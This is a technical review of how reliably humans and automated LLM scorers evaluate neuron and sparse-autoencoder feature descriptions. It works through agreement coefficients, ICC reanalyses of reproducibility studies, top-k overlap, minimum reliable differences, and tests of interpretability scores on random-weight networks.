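*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested people on a task with a right answer. In the first experiment, ten participants saw example images that activate a unit of Inception v1 very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right 92% of the time when the example images were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.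 A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how intuitive they found the synthetic images as explanations. These ratings varied greatly between participants and were neutral on average, even though the images clearly helped people choose correctly. The paper reports accuracy but no coefficient of agreement, which would have been hard to compute because each participant saw different images.

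*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine models and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Of over 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and the newest models were no easier to interpret than Inception v1.

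But these tests used the photographs with the most extreme activations. When the researchers repeated the experiment for two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version were not necessarily easy in the harder versions. A ranking of units therefore depends partly on how extreme the test images are, even when the raters are careful.

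This study reports no coefficient of agreement either, but we can estimate the precision of its scores from its sample sizes. Thirty people judged each unit. If the true accuracy for a unit is 80%, the standard error of its score is about 7 points, so scores anywhere from 66% to 94% would be unsurprising. The researchers aimed for 84 units in each model. Accuracy in a pilot study had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average of 84 units would have a standard error of only about 1.6 points.

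### What the coefficients measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of features on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high by chance, especially if both raters give the same verdict to almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement. The expected share, $p_e$, is what the raters would reach if each gave the same number of positive verdicts as before but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 features as follows:

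| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| **A: interpretable** | 89 | 5 |
| **A: not interpretable** | 5 | 1 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 features. But each calls 94 features interpretable, so they would be expected to agree on 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 88.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.11. Each rater rejects six features, but only one feature is rejected by both. If they had instead both accepted 45 features, both rejected another 45 and disagreed on 10, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80.

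Both raters in the table would still report that 94% of the dictionary is interpretable, but their ratings are almost no help in finding the bad features.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, since it allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. It compares the average disagreement between ratings of the same feature, $D_o$, with the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, $D_e$:

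$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical grades, researchers often use an intraclass correlation. The version called ICC(2,1) describes how far a single rater's grades can be trusted:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The three variances come from real differences between features ($\sigma_f^2$), from some raters being stricter than others ($\sigma_r^2$), and from everything else ($\sigma_e^2$). ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average grade of $k$ raters, so it divides the last two variances by $k$. All these coefficients tend to be low when the features in the sample hardly differ, even if the raters are careful.

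The choice of coefficient can greatly change the result. Suppose one rater gives four features the grades 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two rank the features identically and always differ by one point, so the correlation between their grades is 1. ICC(2,1) is 0.77, and alpha, computed from squared differences, is 0.71. Unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches as agreement, is −0.23.

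### Crowd workers and rare concepts

In most crowdsourced studies of neuron descriptions, workers see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and rate how well a description fits them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measures only recall, the share of activating images that the description covers. It doesn't test whether the description fits weaker activations, or whether other images that match it also activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron activates only on lizards and its description is "animal". Every top image shows an animal, so the description looks perfect. But if 1 image in 1,000 shows a lizard and 400 in 1,000 show an animal, the correlation between the neuron's activity and the presence of an animal is only about 0.04.

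Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measured this correlation over the whole set of test images. Labelling all 50,000 images with three workers each would have cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Labelling a small random sample is cheap but usually uninformative. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, 91% of random samples of 90 images do not contain it, so the correlation cannot be estimated from them.

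Importance sampling solves this problem by drawing informative images more often and then giving them less weight. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text, to guess which images contain the concept. They drew image $i$ with probability $q_i$ and estimated the correlation from the workers' labels:

$$q_i \propto \big|\bar a_i\,\bar s_i + \epsilon\big|, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

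Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar s_i$ is SigLIP's prediction and $\bar c_i$ is the workers' label, all standardised. $S$ is the sample of $n$ images, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing the image in a uniform sample, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives every image some chance of being drawn. An image that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts one tenth as much. In simulations and with real workers, this method needed about one thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach a similar error.

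The second problem was that workers make mistakes. The researchers chose five neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", had nine workers label each of 300 images, and compared the answers with the dataset's own labels. Single ratings were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a worker who labels all 1,000 will report lizards in about 130 images that have none.

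Oikarinen and colleagues pooled the ratings with Bayes' rule. If $y$ of $m$ workers say that the concept is present, each worker errs independently with probability $\eta = 0.13$, and the probability before any rating is $\pi$, then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

With $\pi$ = 1%, a single "yes" raises the probability to only 6%, two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. If SigLIP's estimate is 50%, two are enough for 98%. Pooling that started from SigLIP's estimates needed about a fifth as many ratings as the other methods to reach the same error. When it started from 1% for every image, pooling did about as well as a simple majority vote. Most of the reduction therefore came from SigLIP's estimates rather than from how the human ratings were combined.

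Together the two methods cut the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. The study compared five ways of generating descriptions on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, with two workers for each of 90 images. Linear Explanations came first for both models, with average correlations of 0.21 and 0.24, against 0.18 and 0.19 for the runners-up. But the version in the study was trained on SigLIP's labels, so SigLIP influenced both the descriptions and the test. When the researchers pooled the ratings without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still came first, with 0.18 against 0.16 for one model and 0.15 against 0.12 for the other. Each of these leads is only a little more than one standard error, if the errors of the averages are independent. The paper calls the method clearly the best, which seems too strong a claim based on the ratings alone.

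At this error rate, agreement is also hard to achieve for rare concepts. Two workers who each err independently 13% of the time give the same answer for 77% of images. Their kappa is 0.55 if half of the images show the concept, but only about 0.05 if 1% do. Sparse features are rare by design, so researchers who ask people to label random texts should expect a very low kappa even from fairly accurate raters.

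### Ratings against predictions

A rater who looks for a pattern in 20 texts will often find one, whether or not it is what drives the neuron. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this risk. Their raters saw few texts that fitted a suspected pattern without activating the neuron, so a neuron that responds to only some mentions of music could look just like one that responds to all of them. Raters who read the same texts can all make this mistake, and their agreement will then be high. The mistake is less likely to go unnoticed in a prediction task, because participants must answer before they learn the correct answer. A prediction task also gives an error rate, which a rating can't do without some outside standard.

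But people can predict correctly without understanding the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy activates a unit more strongly. Participants who saw example images for the unit were right 66 to 68% of the time. Those who saw none were still right 60% of the time, so more than half of the improvement over guessing did not come from learning about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63% of the time.

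This is also one of the few prediction studies that report how far participants agreed. The average kappa between pairs of participants was at most 0.40, which Zimmermann and colleagues call systematic but fairly low. They also compared participants with several simple rules, and the closest match was a rule that keeps the most eye-catching part of the photograph visible and ignores the unit. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect where people look rather than what they know about the unit.

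Accuracy on a prediction task should therefore be compared with that of people who have seen no examples, which can be well above 50%. The results of Borowski and colleagues are much stronger by that standard, because their participants were close to chance without examples. But accurate predictions by people or language models do not rule out a second meaning, while raters can at least judge whether the activating inputs belong together, so a study of monosemanticity should use both prediction tasks and ratings.

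### Agreement in recent studies

Reports of agreement are still rare, and some are easy to misread. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators gave 315 sets of ratings to an interpretability system for a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it. They rated seven qualities, such as faithfulness and usefulness. On average, two ratings were within one point of each other 78% of the time and identical 32%. But ICC(2,1) was 0.07, alpha was 0.02, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.02. Even the nine raters' average had an ICC of only 0.38.

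The 78% that the paper takes as a sign of agreement could arise by chance. Two people who pick at random from three neighbouring grades will be within one point of each other 78% of the time and identical 33% of the time, almost exactly as observed. The paper attributes the low coefficients to systematic differences in how evaluators with different expertise use the scale. Differences in strictness may well be part of the problem, and an ICC that disregards them would show how large a part.

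Agreement on SAE features looks much higher in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of SAEs independently rated 40 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B, without seeing the automated scores. They rated the plausibility of the described connection from 1 to 5, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.84. When the scale was reduced to pass or fail, they agreed on 37 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.83. They agreed less on whether a feature's inputs and outputs express the same concept, related concepts or unconnected ones, with 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.58.

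These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. Both raters were specialists, and the sample deliberately included features with low, middling and high automated scores. If both raters had passed about 95% of the features, the same rate of agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.2. Plausibility is also different from having a single meaning. The raters graded how well each description fitted the feature's inputs, which is closer to what most interpretability scores measure, but Liu and colleagues do not report how far those grades agreed. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about the activations of 30 SAE features, but the paper compares their answers with a language model's, not with one another's.

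## Repeating the automated scoring: how far scores reproduce

Researchers can rerun an automated score as often as their budget allows, so its reliability is much easier to study than that of human ratings. In May 2026, Chanin reported that the average score of an SAE varied by only about 0.5% from run to run. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues reported that the scores of individual features depended so heavily on the choice of texts that one run was almost useless for predicting the next. These findings can both be true because independent errors largely cancel out in an average over a thousand features.

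### Separating stable differences from noise

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a simple model of repeated scores. The score of feature $i$ in run $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + v_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all features, $r_i$ is the amount by which the stable score of feature $i$ differs from it, and $v_{ij}$ is the error in that run. If the stable differences have variance $\sigma_f^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, then

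$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

At an ICC of 0.5, errors contribute as much to the variation in scores as real differences between features. ICC(2,1) includes an extra variance term for differences in strictness between human raters. In repeated automated scoring, this term covers runs in which the scores of all features are higher or lower than usual.

Nobody observes these variances directly, so researchers estimate them from two quantities. $M_W$ is the variance of one feature's scores across runs, averaged over features, and it estimates $\sigma_e^2$. $M_B$ is the variance of the features' average scores, multiplied by the number of runs $k$. It estimates $k\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2$, because averaging over $k$ runs shrinks the error variance to $\sigma_e^2/k$ without removing it. This gives

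$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) \approx \frac{M_B - M_W}{M_B + (k-1)M_W}$$

Suppose each feature has five scores, $M_W$ is 0.005, and the features' averages have a variance of 0.003. Then $M_B$ is 0.015 and the ICC is 0.010/0.035 ≈ 0.29. If the features did not really differ, noise alone would give their averages a variance of about 0.001, so $M_B$ would be about 0.005 and the ICC about zero.

By chance, $M_B$ can also be slightly smaller than $M_W$, which makes the estimate negative. The true ICC can't be negative in this model, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call a negative result "simply a bad (unfortunate) estimate". It means that the data show no detectable stable differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues overinterpret their negative values when they describe them as rankings that are less consistent than chance.

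### Four ways of repeating the scores

Van der Ben and colleagues scored features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. For each model, they took features from a BatchTopK SAE trained on a single layer and used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Google's Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

Each experiment changed one condition for up to 267 features. The first compared four text corpora: the Pile (the mixed corpus used to train the SAEs), web pages from C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. The second compared five random samples of ten texts, each drawn from the 100 Pile texts on which the feature was most active. The third compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which read the same ten texts. In the fourth, a language model paraphrased each description three times, and the scorer tested all four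 versions on the same texts.

The table gives the ICCs with their 95% confidence intervals. They are ICC(1,1) for draws and ICC(2,1) for everything else.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.23) | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.53) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.12) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) |
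| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.41) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.23) | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.73) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.65) | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.63) |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.62) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.89) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.37) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.44) |
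| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.90) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.50) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.75) |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.96) | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.95) | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.90) |

Changing the texts made scores far less reproducible than rewording the description did. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of 0.75 or more good. Every ICC was poor when the texts changed. When only the wording of the description changed, the ICCs for simulation and detection were good on both models, and the ICC for purity was moderate on one and good on the other.

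Fuzzing had poor reliability in every experiment, even under paraphrasing. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that it responds to surface wording instead of meaning, but fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If the scorer can hardly do the task, its scores will show few stable differences between features, and the ICC will be low whatever the wording. Fuzzing also had the highest ICC of the four scores when the draw changed, so it was not the least reliable score in every respect.

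### New draws of texts

For detection, the ICC across draws was 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus. These values are low partly because the test was short. The scorer answered yes or no for ten activating texts and ten others, so each wrong answer lowered the score by 0.05. Within a draw, the detection scores of the Pythia features had a standard deviation of about 0.056. With an ICC of 0.178, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the errors, equal to one wrong answer, and about 0.02 for the stable differences between features, less than half of one wrong answer.

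The features also scored only 0.62 on average. A longer test, or a sample with a wider range of feature quality, would probably give a higher ICC. This test could not distinguish these features from one another, but another detection test might.

Simulation and purity did even worse, with ICCs at or below zero. On Apertus, both confidence intervals lie entirely below zero, so bad luck is not a good explanation. A better one is in the paper's appendix, which gives the average score of all features in each draw:

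| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Fifth | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

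Average detection scores were stable between draws here, but average simulation and purity scores were not, although Van der Ben and colleagues write that average scores were stable under most conditions. Each average covers more than 150 features, so independent errors would move the simulation averages by only about 0.02. Something that affected all features at once must have changed between draws, in nearly the same way for both models. Perhaps the random seed selected the same positions in every feature's ranking of 100 texts, but the paper does not explain the pattern.

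Shared shifts of this kind distort ICC(1,1). If their variance is $\sigma_c^2$, Liljequist and colleagues show that the formula estimates

$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) \approx \frac{\sigma_f^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}$$

The shifts make each feature's scores vary more across draws, but they don't make the features' averages differ more, because every feature goes through the same five shifts. The estimate therefore falls, and drops below zero once $\sigma_c^2/k$ exceeds $\sigma_f^2$. Liljequist and colleagues advise against ICC(1,1) when shifts are shared. They recommend reporting both ICC(2,1), the absolute-agreement ICC, which counts the shifts as error, and a consistency ICC, which ignores them.

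The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough correction for the shifts in simulation scores on Pythia. They give $\sigma_c^2 \approx 0.057$ and $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2 \approx 0.072$. With the reported ICC of −0.021, the formula yields $\sigma_f^2 \approx 0.009$. The consistency ICC is then about 0.009/0.072 ≈ 0.12, and ICC(2,1) is about 0.07. The shifts can therefore explain why the reported ICC is negative, but reliability is still very poor after correcting for them.

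One Pythia feature shows both problems. In all five draws, the explainer described it in almost identical words, as responding to algebraic equations and similar mathematical text. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Van der Ben and colleagues rightly conclude that the test texts caused this variation, since the description hardly changed. But much of the variation was not specific to this feature. Four of the five simulation scores were within 0.09 of their draw's average, and the second was 0.46 above it.

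In the corpus experiment, 258 Pythia features activated on at least one text from the Pile, but only 143 of them activated on ten or more. If the features in the draw experiment were similar, many of them can't have had 100 activating texts to fill their pools. The paper doesn't report how such features were handled. If their pools were filled with texts that didn't activate them, some draws would have contained few activating texts, and the ICCs would understate how reliable the scores are for features with enough of them.

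### New corpora

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because the differences in score may be real. A feature for legal terms can have a clear meaning in court rulings and none in computer code, so a lower score on the code may be correct.

Some of the published examples fit this reading. On the Pile, the explainer described one Pythia feature as responding to bacterial species, often in the context of infection. On GitHub, it described the same feature as responding to computer viruses. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, so both descriptions worked fairly well. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature stands for a broad concept of viruses or infection. It could also have two meanings, with each corpus containing mainly one of them. High scores on both corpora fit either view, so choosing between them again depends on what counts as one concept.

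Another feature, from Apertus, looks worse. Its four descriptions mention titles and headings (the Pile), the ends of phrases (C4), passive constructions (Wikipedia) and assembly language (GitHub), and its simulation scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.81. The feature may be polysemantic, with a different meaning dominating in each corpus, or the explainer may be finding patterns in ten texts that have little to do with the feature. Neither the high score on C4 nor the low one on GitHub can show which explanation is right.

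Van der Ben and colleagues argue that real specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. This is a good argument, but the experiment can't separate specialisation from sampling noise, because changing the corpus also changes which texts are drawn. Researchers could separate the two by taking several draws from each corpus and checking whether scores vary more between corpora than within them.

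The corpus also determines which features receive a score. Of the Pythia features, 258 activated at least once on the Pile sample, but only 215 did on the Wikipedia sample. Requiring ten activating texts would have removed about half of the Apertus features. Two studies of the same SAE can therefore average scores over rather different sets of features.

### New explainers and new wording

Switching the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini left detection scores fairly reliable, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85. Simulation scores were less reliable, with ICCs of 0.57 and 0.44, although their average barely changed (0.74 with one explainer and 0.75 with the other on Pythia). Both explainers are small, inexpensive models of similar ability. Larger gaps in ability matter more, as Puri and colleagues found when they replaced a small explainer with GPT-4o.

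Van der Ben and colleagues point out a weakness in their good results for paraphrasing. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have produced wordings that it interprets the same way as the originals. When they repeated the test on Pythia with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, simulation and detection remained good, at 0.80 and 0.87, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46. The exact wording of a description does not seem to be a serious problem, at least for simulation and detection.

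Van der Ben and colleagues also tried to rank all these sources of variation with a variance components model. It treats a score as an overall average plus random contributions from the feature, the corpus, the draw, the explainer and so on, and estimates the variance of each contribution. In the appendix's estimates for simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the type of SAE for 2%. For detection, the corpus accounts for 60% and the draw for 20%.

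These percentages are only a rough guide. The main text gives 59% for the draw where the appendix has 50%. The five shares also add up to about 100%, which leaves no share for stable differences between features, although the paper's formula includes those differences in the total. The figures can therefore show which of the five sources are larger, but not how much of the variation in scores is noise. Part of the draw's large share for simulation and purity must come from the unexplained shifts between draws.

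### Overlap among the top features

Researchers often use scores to pick a few features for closer study or for changing a model's behaviour. What matters then is whether the same features come out on top each time. The Jaccard index measures this for the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs, $A$ and $B$:

$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two random sets also overlap a little. If each contains $k$ of $N$ features, they share $k^2/N$ on average, which gives a chance level of about

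$$J_k^{\text{chance}} = \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

The lift is the observed index divided by this chance level, so a lift of 1 means the overlap is no better than random. With 240 features and $k = 10$, the chance level is 10/470 ≈ 0.021. Two top-ten lists that share one feature have an index of 1/19 ≈ 0.053 and a lift of 2.5. Identical lists have a lift of 47.

For detection, the average lift between draws was 2.1 on Pythia, or slightly less than one shared feature in ten, and 1.0 on Apertus. For simulation, it was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. Almost none of the ten best features from one draw would have been among the ten best in the next. With paraphrased descriptions, the lift for detection on Pythia was 43, or nine shared features out of ten.

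The top ten features can change even when the ICC is good. When the explainer changed, detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75, but the two top tens shared only one feature, a lift of 2.6. Since detection scores came in steps of 0.05, many features must have tied, and the order of tied features is arbitrary. The ICC also reflects the whole range of scores, so it can be high because bad features consistently score low, even if the order of the best ones is mostly noise.

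### Why averages are steadier

Chanin reran the automated interpretability score in *SAEBench* five times with different random seeds. The score is a form of detection that uses 14 texts per feature. Each run drew 1,000 features from an SAE with about 65,000, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Three other SAEs, for Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.004. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviations were 0.002 to 0.003.

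The average can be this stable even if individual scores have large errors. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 features divides the standard deviation of a single score by √1000 ≈ 32. A standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003 for the average therefore implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 to 0.1 for a single feature. In a test with 14 texts, one wrong answer lowers the score by 1/14 ≈ 0.07. The score of a typical feature could thus change by one or two answers between runs while the average changed only in the third decimal place.

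The detection scores in the draw experiment behaved in the same way. On Apertus, their ICC was only 0.071, but their average over 159 features stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws. Averaging did not help with the simulation scores in the same experiment, because their errors were shared across features. Their average ranged from −0.13 to 0.46.

Chanin's two kinds of rerun could, in principle, reveal how reliable the individual scores are. With a fixed set of features, only the errors $\sigma_e^2$ make the average vary. With a new random set each time, the variance of the average reflects $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2$. The ICC is then one minus the ratio of the first variance to the second. This gives 1 − (0.002/0.004)² = 0.75 for the larger Gemma SAE, 0.44 for the Llama SAE, and 0 for the smaller Gemma SAE. These values vary so widely because the published figures have only three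 decimal places and five reruns are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Chanin's experiment shows that the averages are steady, but it provides almost no information about the reliability of single features' scores.

### How many draws a single feature needs

Averaging also helps within a single feature, if researchers score it on several draws and use the mean. Averaging over $k$ draws leaves the stable differences as they are and divides the error variance by $k$. If $\rho$ is the ICC of one draw, the ICC of the average is

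$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they make it longer. For detection on Pythia, with $\rho = 0.178$, five draws give

$$\rho_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.178}{1 + 4 \times 0.178} = \frac{0.890}{1.712} \approx 0.52$$

On Pythia, five draws are enough to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. On Apertus, where $\rho$ is 0.071, the same targets take 14 and 40 draws. The confidence intervals are wide, and the number of draws needed to reach 0.75 on Pythia could be anywhere from 10 to 21.

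The formula assumes that the errors in different draws are independent. They can't be fully independent here, because 14 draws of ten texts each from a pool of 100 must reuse some texts. With more draws, the average approaches the score for this particular pool, which could still differ from the score for another sample of the same corpus.

Using more texts per test might improve reliability with less computation than repeating the whole procedure. Five draws of 20 texts use as many test texts as one draw of 100, but they also require five descriptions. Since paraphrasing did little harm to detection scores, most of the benefit of repetition probably comes from the extra texts. EleutherAI's version of detection, which uses 70 texts per feature, should therefore be more reliable than the 20-text version. If reliability depended only on the number of texts, the formula would predict an ICC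 of about 0.43 on Pythia.

### The smallest difference worth reporting

For averages, the practical question is how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. Chanin's answer starts from one run of each SAE. If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two runs has variance $2\sigma^2$. Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly, so Chanin replaces it with the standard deviation $s$ from the five reruns. To allow for the uncertainty in $s$, the test uses the *t* distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, whose two-sided 95% limit is 2.776. The minimum reliable difference is

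$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

With $s = 0.004$, this comes to 0.016, so a lead of 0.01 from one run of each SAE could be noise. A constant answer already scores about 0.71 in *SAEBench*, which makes 0.016 between 5% and 6% of the usable range.

Researchers can detect smaller differences by running the score several times per SAE. For $S$ runs of each, Chanin gives the formula

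$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

For three runs, the *t* value is 2.776 and the threshold is 2.776 × √(2/3) × $s$ ≈ 2.27$s$. For five runs, the threshold is 2.306 × √(2/5) × $s$ ≈ 1.46$s$. The paper's rounded values of 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$ do not follow from its own formula and are too lenient. With $s = 0.004$, the correct thresholds are about 0.009 for three runs and 0.006 for five. The formula also assumes that $s$ comes from the new runs. If researchers reuse the value from Chanin's five reruns, the degrees of freedom stay at 4 and the threshold for five runs rises to 1.76$s$.

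Chanin recommends treating 0.016 as a rule of thumb and recalculating it for each SAE, because for some benchmarks the noise differs by a factor of about two between SAEs. The threshold covers only the noise from rerunning the score on a finished SAE. A claim that one training method is better than another must also account for differences between training runs, which can be larger. Even a difference above the threshold does not necessarily reflect better features, because a score can repeat almost perfectly and still miss serious damage to an SAE, as Chanin found with scrambled dictionaries.

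### A stability check and its limits

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before researchers interpret differences in scores. Researchers would repeat the scoring several times, changing only one condition, and then compute the ICC and the lift for the top features. By default they would change the draw, because new draws take little effort and often reduce reproducibility the most. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its lift is at least 2. Van der Ben and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum condition and does not establish validity.

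They also propose a reporting checklist with five entries:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and the method of selecting them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The check suits studies that select individual features, but it is less suitable for comparing whole SAEs, which is the use van der Ben and colleagues emphasise. Detection scores on Apertus fail the check badly, yet their average barely changed between draws. A score could also have a high consistency ICC even though its average varies widely from run to run. Researchers who compare SAEs should therefore also report how much the average varies between runs, as Chanin does.

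The threshold for the lift is too easy to pass. In a pool of 240 features, a single shared feature among the top ten gives a lift of 2.5. In a pool of 1,000, it gives a lift of more than 10, even though the other nine features differ. The number of shared features is easier to interpret and would be worth reporting next to the lift.

The checklist leaves out the scorer, and van der Ben and colleagues used only one, so their results don't show how much scores change when another model does the scoring. *C²R* rescored features with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of scores had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on how the SAE was trained. That is reassuring, but the two scorers come from the same company, and a correlation ignores any difference in their average scores. The checklist should also include the mix of activating and non-activating test texts, which determines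 the chance level of a detection score.

The experiments also covered only one layer of each model. Van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for other scorers, layers or types of SAE, and the exact ICCs will probably differ. Researchers who want to rely on an individual feature's score will need to measure its reliability with their own texts, scorer and SAE.

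## Scores of random networks and scrambled dictionaries

A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can test for this with a negative control: they remove the property that the score should measure, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the score is responding to something else. To test interpretability scores this way, researchers have randomised the language model and parts of the SAE, so that the randomised components have learned nothing.

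If a score doesn't fall when researchers remove a property, this is evidence that the score doesn't measure it. The score may still be a valid measure of something else.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions of the model:

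- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding

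In the three random versions, the activations depend consistently on the text, although the network has learned nothing about how to process it. The noise control removes this consistency by giving a word a different vector every time it occurs.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each SAE. Heap and colleagues measured fuzzing and detection by the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the fuzzing results of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while those of the noise control were near chance. Detection results were similar, as were the results for the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

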